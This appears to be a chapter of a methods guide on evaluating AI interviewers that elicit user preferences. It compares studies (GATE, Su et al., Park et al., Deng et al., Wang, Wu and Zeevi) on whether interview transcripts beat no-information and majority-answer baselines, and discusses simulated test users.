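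An interviewer that learns someone's reading tastes doesn't start with a list of subjects to track. A builder could have a model draft ten subjects, as OPEN does, and mark each one as covered after a single answer. In Mixtral's interview, nine of the ten would still have been open after ten turns. The list should leave room for subjects the user adds, or the interviewer will miss them.

### Reading ten transcripts

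Before showing the interviewer to anyone, the builder should take the interview as a user would. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), which reports two studies that used custom versions of ChatGPT as interviewers, recommends checking the interviewer's behaviour from the participant's side, with the same access participants will have.

Ten transcripts from real users will usually reveal the common faults. A fault that occurs in one interview in five has a chance of $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%, of appearing at least once in ten. For a fault in one interview in twenty, the chance is only about 40%, so rare faults need a larger sample or an automatic check. The list below covers only the interviewer's conduct, so a transcript can pass every check and still lack the evidence the predictor needs.

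| Check | What to mark | When to worry |
|---|---|---|
| Topics covered | Each new subject, and the longest run of questions on one subject | The run goes past two or three questions and the answers are mostly "no" |
| Repeated questions | Questions that ask for the same thing in new words, or ask how firmly the user holds a stated preference | They appear before the end of the interview |
| Compound questions | Questions that need two answers, including those with one question mark | The user answers only one part |
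| Answers ignored | Facts that a later question overlooks, and earlier choices that the interviewer never compares | The interviewer asks for something it already has, or the answers get shorter |
| Requests to change subject | Each request and the question that follows it | The next question returns to the old subject |

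## Testing whether the transcript predicts the user's decisions

An interviewer can ask clear, varied questions one at a time and still produce a transcript that doesn't help the predictor. To test whether the transcript helps, a builder has to ask the user to decide some new cases and check how many of those decisions the predictor gets right.

### The procedure and its two baselines

1. Collect cases like those the predictor will face in use, and keep them out of the interviewer's prompt.
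2. Interview the user.
3. Have the user decide every case without looking at the transcript or at any prediction.
4. Have the predictor decide the same cases from the transcript.
5. Have the same model decide them with no transcript, as an ordinary person might. This is the no-information baseline.
6. For each case, take the answer that most of the *other* users gave. This is the majority baseline.
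7. Compare the three scores.

Step 6 leaves the user out because the baseline would otherwise use her own answer to predict that answer. If she were one of three people and the other two disagreed, her answer would decide the majority, so the baseline would always predict it correctly.

The predictor's score means little without the scores of methods that don't use the interview. Suppose the predictor gets 12 of the tennis reader's 16 articles right. The model might have got 11 right without knowing anything about her, because few people want to read a dull story about bond yields. If predicting what most other users chose gets 13 right, the app would do better to ignore her interview and show her what they like.

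The no-information baseline isolates what the transcript adds, since the model and the cases stay the same. But if the model has a poor idea of how people in this group behave, a transcript could raise its score just by revealing that the user is, say, a student in her twenties, even if most of her answers are the ones any student would give. The majority baseline catches this, but it depends on a sample of other users and predicts poorly when those users disagree.

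Li and colleagues used only the no-information baseline in their GATE experiment. They did not publish a comparison with the majority answer, which would probably have been right on more than 60% of the judgements.

### An hour of questions and 25 dilemmas

Su and colleagues ran the test with both baselines on 46 adults, 20 of them in October 2025 and 26 in September 2026. Most were in their twenties, and about half lived in China and half in North America. The interviewer, a DeepSeek model, asked ten open-ended questions, one on each of ten psychological domains chosen in advance, such as fears, coping with stress and sense of meaning. It then wrote three to five follow-ups based on the person's own words. Participants typed their answers, which took about an hour.

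Participants then answered 25 dilemmas, none of which had a correct answer. They chose among three or four courses of action in 17 of them, gave a rating on a five-point scale in seven, and ranked five options in one. One dilemma was about a friend who keeps cancelling plans, and another was about a suspect in a case with too little evidence. GPT-5 predicted each person's answers. Each prediction scored 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, except that the ranking could earn partial credit. Random guessing would score about 0.25.

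| Basis for the prediction | First 20 people | Next 26 people | All 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.399 | 0.402 | 0.400 |
| Ten main answers only | 0.401 | 0.391 | 0.395 |
| Interviewer's summary | 0.393 | 0.385 | 0.388 |
| No information about the person | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.392 |
| Majority answer | 0.358 | 0.426 | 0.407 |

Predictions from the full transcript scored 0.008 higher than those from a model given no information about the person, which is one more correct answer for every five people interviewed. They scored slightly below the majority-answer baseline. No part of the interview reliably beat either baseline. Results were no better with a different predictor, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, which scored 0.357 with the full transcript and 0.372 without it.

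The results from the two groups of participants show why a test needs both baselines. In the first group, the transcript appears to add 0.041 if the majority answer is the only baseline. In the second, it appears to add 0.037 if the uninformed model is the only baseline. Each gain disappears when the other baseline is added.

On the rating questions, the transcript may even have made the predictions worse. GPT-5 came within one point of the person's answer 81% of the time with no information and 68% of the time with the full transcript. Su and colleagues don't explain the drop. Without information about someone, a model can guess near the middle of the scale and rarely be far wrong, and the transcript may have led GPT-5 to guess further from the middle.

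### Where the predictions went wrong

A wrong prediction could mean that the transcript lacked the necessary evidence or that the predictor misused it. To separate the two, Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 review GPT-5's 453 wrong predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas. In 85% of them, Claude found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. GPT-5 had overlooked a relevant passage in 4%, failed to combine several passages in another 4%, and drawn the wrong conclusion from a relevant passage in 7%. In that last group, it often overestimated people's patience. For example, when a friend kept cancelling, it predicted that people would talk things over, but they had chosen to withdraw or set a limit.

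The auditor had been shown the right answers, so hindsight could have affected what it counted as evidence. It found relevant evidence for 63% of a sample of correct predictions but only 15% of the wrong ones. Su and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise without showing it any answers or predictions, and it found relevant evidence for 52% of the 782 combinations of person and dilemma. Most of the evidence was weak, and the person had said something explicit about that kind of situation in only nine combinations. Where there was evidence, the option it favoured was the person's real choice 35% of the time, compared with 48% for the majority answer.

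GPT-5's accuracy was also about the same with evidence in the transcript (0.431) as without it (0.410). The uninformed model, which never saw a transcript, showed the same small difference. No human reviewed these audits. In 81% of combinations, a second auditor, an OpenAI model, agreed with the first about whether the transcript contained evidence. The second auditor attributed slightly more of the errors to missing evidence.

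The follow-ups did raise GPT-5's success rate at guessing people's Myers-Briggs types, from 0.326 to 0.543, and Su and colleagues base their distinction between traits and decision policies partly on that gain. But the contrast depends heavily on this one measure. For the Big Five, the set of traits that most personality researchers use, the follow-ups raised the score only from 0.604 to 0.617.

The study's margin of error is about three percentage points, which is too wide to detect a gain of 0.01, the amount the news app's stopping rule treated as worth a minute of the user's time. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so measuring a gain that small would take nearly 500 of them.

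### Two-hour interviews and survey answers

Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported much better results from longer interviews. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, an AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 US adults for two hours, and a language model then answered survey questions as each person would. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) gives the headline result, which is that the model reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as they reproduced their own two weeks later. (The figure of 0.83 in *Synthetic Personalities* is close to this. The paper has since been revised, which may explain the difference.)

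The score is the same ratio of accuracy to consistency. If a person repeats 80% of her answers and the model predicts 68% of her answers correctly, the score is $0.68/0.80=0.85$. Dividing by consistency avoids penalizing the model for answers that the person changes from one week to the next, which no interview could help it predict. But the ratio doesn't show how much the interview contributed. In *Synthetic Personalities*, a model given only people's demographic details scored 0.74, and the interview added about 0.09.

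Su and colleagues can't calculate this ratio because they did not ask anyone to answer the dilemmas a second time. They did include five pairs of questions that put the same trade-off in two different settings, and participants took the same side in both settings only 33% of the time. GPT-5's predictions were more consistent, taking the same side 60% of the time with no information and 48% with the full transcript. These pairs don't measure how well people repeat their answers, since a new setting can be a good reason to change one's mind. But if people's choices depend this much on the setting, GPT-5 would probably have made some of its errors after any interview, and an accuracy of 0.400 may be closer to the best possible than it looks.

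Deng, Liu and colleagues raise a different objection in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*. Park's interviews covered political views, values and family background, which the survey also covers, so some of the accuracy could come from the model repeating answers from the transcript.

This overlap is a serious problem for the claim that an interview captures a whole person. It matters less to someone building a news app, because the app's interviewer should ask about the subjects it will have to predict, as long as it doesn't ask about the test articles themselves. The overlap also helps explain why Park's interviews worked so much better than Su's. Park's were tested on a survey, which asks for opinions of the kind the interviews had collected, while Su's were tested on dilemmas, which ask what people would do when two of those opinions conflict.

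### Adaptive questions against fixed ones

None of these results shows whether it helps to write each question in response to the last answer. Neither Park and colleagues nor Li and colleagues had a group that answered a fixed set of questions. Asking everybody the same ten good questions might therefore have worked as well as GATE.

Su and colleagues compared adaptive follow-ups with fixed questions in their second group of 26 people. Each person answered the adaptive follow-ups and, after the dilemmas, four fixed questions. One asked them to name a principle they usually follow and describe a time they broke it. GPT-5 scored 0.402 when given the ten main answers plus the adaptive follow-ups, and 0.394 when given the fixed ones instead. The adaptive questions did better for 12 people and the fixed ones for 14. The fixed questions produced about a quarter less text, which would count against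 them, but people answered them after making their decisions, which could have helped.

Deng and colleagues compared larger groups and registered the analysis in advance. They randomly assigned homeowners to one of two half-hour spoken interviews about replacing windows and doors. GPT-5.1 asked 139 people adaptive questions, while 154 people answered set questions on the same topics with no follow-ups. Everyone then rated two mailers and two commercials on five-point scales and ranked some marketing claims, and a Gemini model predicted their responses. In the table, a rating accuracy of 1 means the prediction matched the rating exactly, and 0 means it was at the opposite end of the scale. The ranking score runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order.

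| What the model knew | Ratings, fixed questions | Ratings, adaptive questions | Rankings, fixed questions | Rankings, adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 0.726 | 0.731 | 0.260 | 0.314 |
| Demographics, interview and personality scales | 0.742 | 0.743 | 0.344 | 0.345 |

The extra information made little difference, and adaptive questions did no better than fixed ones. An accuracy of 0.742 means the predicted rating was off by 1.03 points on average, compared with 1.10 for the model that had only demographics. Even that small gain might not come from the interview, because the model also received questionnaire answers on traits such as price consciousness.

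Participants spoke 952 words on average in the adaptive interviews, compared with 609 when the questions were fixed, and the adaptive interviews brought out 238 distinct customer needs, compared with 188. A company would learn more from them about what homeowners care about, but the additional material did not help predict how a given homeowner would react to a commercial.

Adaptive questions may still help when there is time for only a few. Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, using answers that people had already given to a survey of values and beliefs. They had GPT-5-mini estimate how each of 2,058 personas would answer every survey question. For each new person, their system assigns every persona a probability of being the best fit and updates these probabilities after each answer. The adaptive version uses the answers so far to calculate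 which question to ask next, much as OPEN does, while the fixed version asks everyone the same questions, chosen in advance.

The system then predicts the person's answers to five other questions. The table gives the log loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the system gave to the actual answer. Lower is better, and bold marks the better score in each pair. The test included 17,692 real people. The simulated people were drawn from the personas themselves.

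| Questions asked | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people, adaptive | **1.019** | **1.006** | 1.001 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Real people, fixed | 1.039 | 1.020 | **0.991** | **0.977** | **0.988** |
| Simulated people, adaptive | **1.089** | **1.068** | **1.055** | **1.043** | **1.011** |
| Simulated people, fixed | 1.104 | 1.094 | 1.080 | 1.074 | 1.029 |

With real people, the adaptive version did better than the fixed set after five and ten questions and worse from 15 on. (According to the paper's text, it was ahead up to 15, but in the paper's results the fixed set is already ahead by then.) The differences are small. A log loss of 1.019 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.36 on the right answer, and 0.977 corresponds to 0.38.

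Wang, Wu and Zeevi attribute the reversal to the mismatch between real people and the personas. An adaptive system asks the question that would best separate the personas it currently rates as likely. If early answers point it to the wrong personas, it uses the remaining questions to tell those apart. A fixed set of questions covers a wider range because it ignores the early answers. A prompted interviewer can make a similar mistake, as when Mixtral kept asking about post-apocalyptic fiction.

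A five-minute interview probably has time for about as many questions as the adaptive version needed to perform better, so this result somewhat supports GATE's design. But the system could only choose from questions with four set answers, and results may differ for open-ended questions that follow up on a remark.

### Why GATE did better than the one-hour interview

A five-minute interview with GPT-4 significantly improved predictions about articles, while an hour-long interview with a newer model did not improve predictions about dilemmas. The most likely reason is that Li and colleagues, who ran the five-minute interviews, aimed their questions at the decisions they were going to test. They instructed their interviewer to learn which articles a person would read or when the person thought it was ethical to steal bread. The interviewer in the one-hour study had instructions to understand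 the person as completely as possible, with no mention of the dilemmas.

The audit supports this reading, since the most common problem was that the transcript contained nothing relevant to the choice. A further test by Deng and colleagues also supports it. The model predicted ratings better when it was first given the person's response to the other commercial, and likewise for the mailers and the claims. Deng and colleagues also found that predictions were more accurate when the reasons people gave for their reactions could be traced to something in the interview. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment is also consistent with this reading, since past choices predicted new ones well when the new lotteries closely resembled the old.

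But the questions' aim doesn't explain everything. Su and colleagues' fixed questions were closer to the dilemmas than their main questions because they asked about real compromises and broken rules. GPT-5 cited the fixed questions in 59% of its predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas, compared with 38% for the adaptive follow-ups, but this didn't make its predictions more accurate. Su and colleagues argue that such questions have to be even closer to the decisions. That may be right, but nobody has yet shown it with dilemmas.

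The harder case is GATE's own moral task, where even questions about particular thefts did not clearly beat a written prompt. The interviews did beat GPT-4's uninformed guesses, which the one-hour interviews never managed with GPT-5. Aim could account for that difference, but so could several others:

- Every test case in the GATE task was about stealing bread, so a single general remark could bear on all 28. The 25 dilemmas had little in common.
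- GATE participants answered yes or no, while most of the dilemmas had at least three options.
- GATE's *p(correct)* score rises when a predictor becomes more confident in the right direction. Su and colleagues counted only exact matches.
- Li and colleagues had no majority baseline. If GPT-4 began with a mistaken idea of how most people judge theft, any interview might have corrected it, without teaching the model anything peculiar to that person.

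The type of preference probably matters as well, because an interview can collect a preference the person can already put into words more easily than a trade-off she has never had to make. If the tennis reader says she avoids politics, that answer predicts her decision on every political article. If she says she values honesty and loyalty, we still can't predict what she would do in a dilemma where the two conflict, and she may not know herself until she faces one.

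In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, however, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues cite a study by Chopra and Haaland in which AI-led interviews predicted people's behaviour six months later. If those predictions beat both baselines, transcripts can carry information about what people do as well as what they think.

### Does the interview change the decisions?

The test assumes that the user would have made the same decisions without the interview. As evidence, Li and colleagues report that users answered yes to each test case about as often after an interview as after writing a prompt.

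This comparison can miss large changes. Suppose that 30 readers would split evenly over a satirical article, with 15 saying yes. An interview makes six of the fifteen change to no, and six of the others change to yes. The share who say yes is still 50%, although 12 of the 30 have changed their minds. In general, if $n_{\text{no}\to\text{yes}}$ people move one way and $n_{\text{yes}\to\text{no}}$ move the other, out of $N$, the share changes by

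$$\frac{n_{\text{no}\to\text{yes}}-n_{\text{yes}\to\text{no}}}{N}$$

and equal movements cancel. The check would only catch an interview that pushed most people in the same direction.

Shifts that cancel out are quite plausible. Questions about stealing bread might lead a person slightly inclined to excuse the theft to form a principle and apply it to every test case. A person slightly inclined to condemn the theft might do the same in the opposite direction. The shares would stay the same, but both people would have become easier to predict, and the improvement in accuracy would be attributed to the predictor.

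The groups were also small for this purpose, with 30 people writing prompts and 92 being interviewed on the article task. If the true share for an article were 50% in both groups, the observed shares would often differ by ten percentage points by chance. A real shift of that size on one article would be hard to notice, though a shift in the same direction on all 16 articles would be noticeable.

A better check is to see how often each person's answers change. One group decides the cases, has the interview and decides them again. Another group decides them twice with no interview in between. If 25% of the answers change in the first group and 10% in the second, the interview probably accounts for the extra 15 points. Deciding the cases beforehand could itself influence people, but it would influence both groups. Wuttke and colleagues note that preset answer options can give people ideas they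 didn't already have, so it would be worth running this check separately for yes-or-no and open-ended questions.

GATE participants could read their transcripts during the test, which could also have raised the scores. They rated how much they had looked back, but this rating can't show whether they changed any answers to match. The effect could be large enough to matter. Suppose the transcript conflicts with a participant's first reaction on 10% of cases, she goes along with the transcript on half of these, and the predictor gives 0.8 to whichever answer fits the transcript. Then *p(correct)* rises from 0.2 to 0.8 on the 5% of cases where she changes her answer, which raises the average over all cases by $0.05\times0.6=0.03$.

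People who had written a prompt could also look back at it, so the comparison between methods may be less affected than the comparison with a baseline that has no information about the user. Hiding the transcript would remove the problem, as would waiting a week or two between the interview and the test. Either would be closer to real use, since people don't usually reread an interview before choosing an article.

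An interview can change a user's decisions, and that isn't always bad. Someone who has just worked out why she excuses some thefts and not others may prefer the app to follow her considered view. In that case, the test should measure the decisions she makes after she has had time to think, and the builder should say so. For a news app, where she will choose at a glance, her quick reactions are better to measure.

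### Simulated users as test subjects

Because tests with people are slow and expensive, researchers often have a language model play the user. Li and colleagues did this with GPT-4. For the article task, they gave the model a short biography, such as that of a junior surgeon who runs marathons and is learning languages. For the loaf-of-bread task, they gave it a moral theory to follow, and for the email task, a pattern for valid addresses. They told the model to answer as briefly as possible and ran each interview for five turns. They then recalculated the human scores by number of turns to compare the two sets of results.

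The methods that did well with simulated users generally did well with people in the article and email tasks, but not in the moral task. Li and colleagues suggest that a single persona may not capture the subtleties of moral reasoning. A simulated Kantian applies one theory to every scenario, while a real participant may say that stealing is wrong and then excuse several thefts. Participants in the one-hour study were similarly inconsistent on the paired dilemmas.

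The agreement on the other two tasks is limited evidence that simulated users can help to rank methods, and it doesn't show that they answer as any particular person would. The email task had at most four methods to rank, so a fairly good match could happen by chance.

The study by Wang, Wu and Zeevi shows that testing on simulated users can reverse a conclusion. The simulated people came from the same personas that the system used, and the adaptive version beat the fixed one with them at every number of questions in the table. With real people, the adaptive version lost its lead by the fifteenth question. A builder who had tested only on simulated people would have chosen adaptive questions for a 20-question survey, even though the fixed set would have predicted better.

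The same problem can arise whenever the simulated user shares assumptions with the system it is testing. A language model playing a user from a written profile has a settled answer to most questions and usually gives it at greater length than a person would. An interviewer that depends on consistent, detailed answers will look better in simulation than with real users.

Simulated users are still useful for checking whether an interviewer repeats itself or breaks down, and for discarding poor versions before testing them on people. For tastes and formats, they can also suggest which of two versions to try first, but a builder should repeat the comparison with real people and both baselines before relying on the result. For moral judgements, the available evidence gives no reason to trust a ranking based on simulated users.
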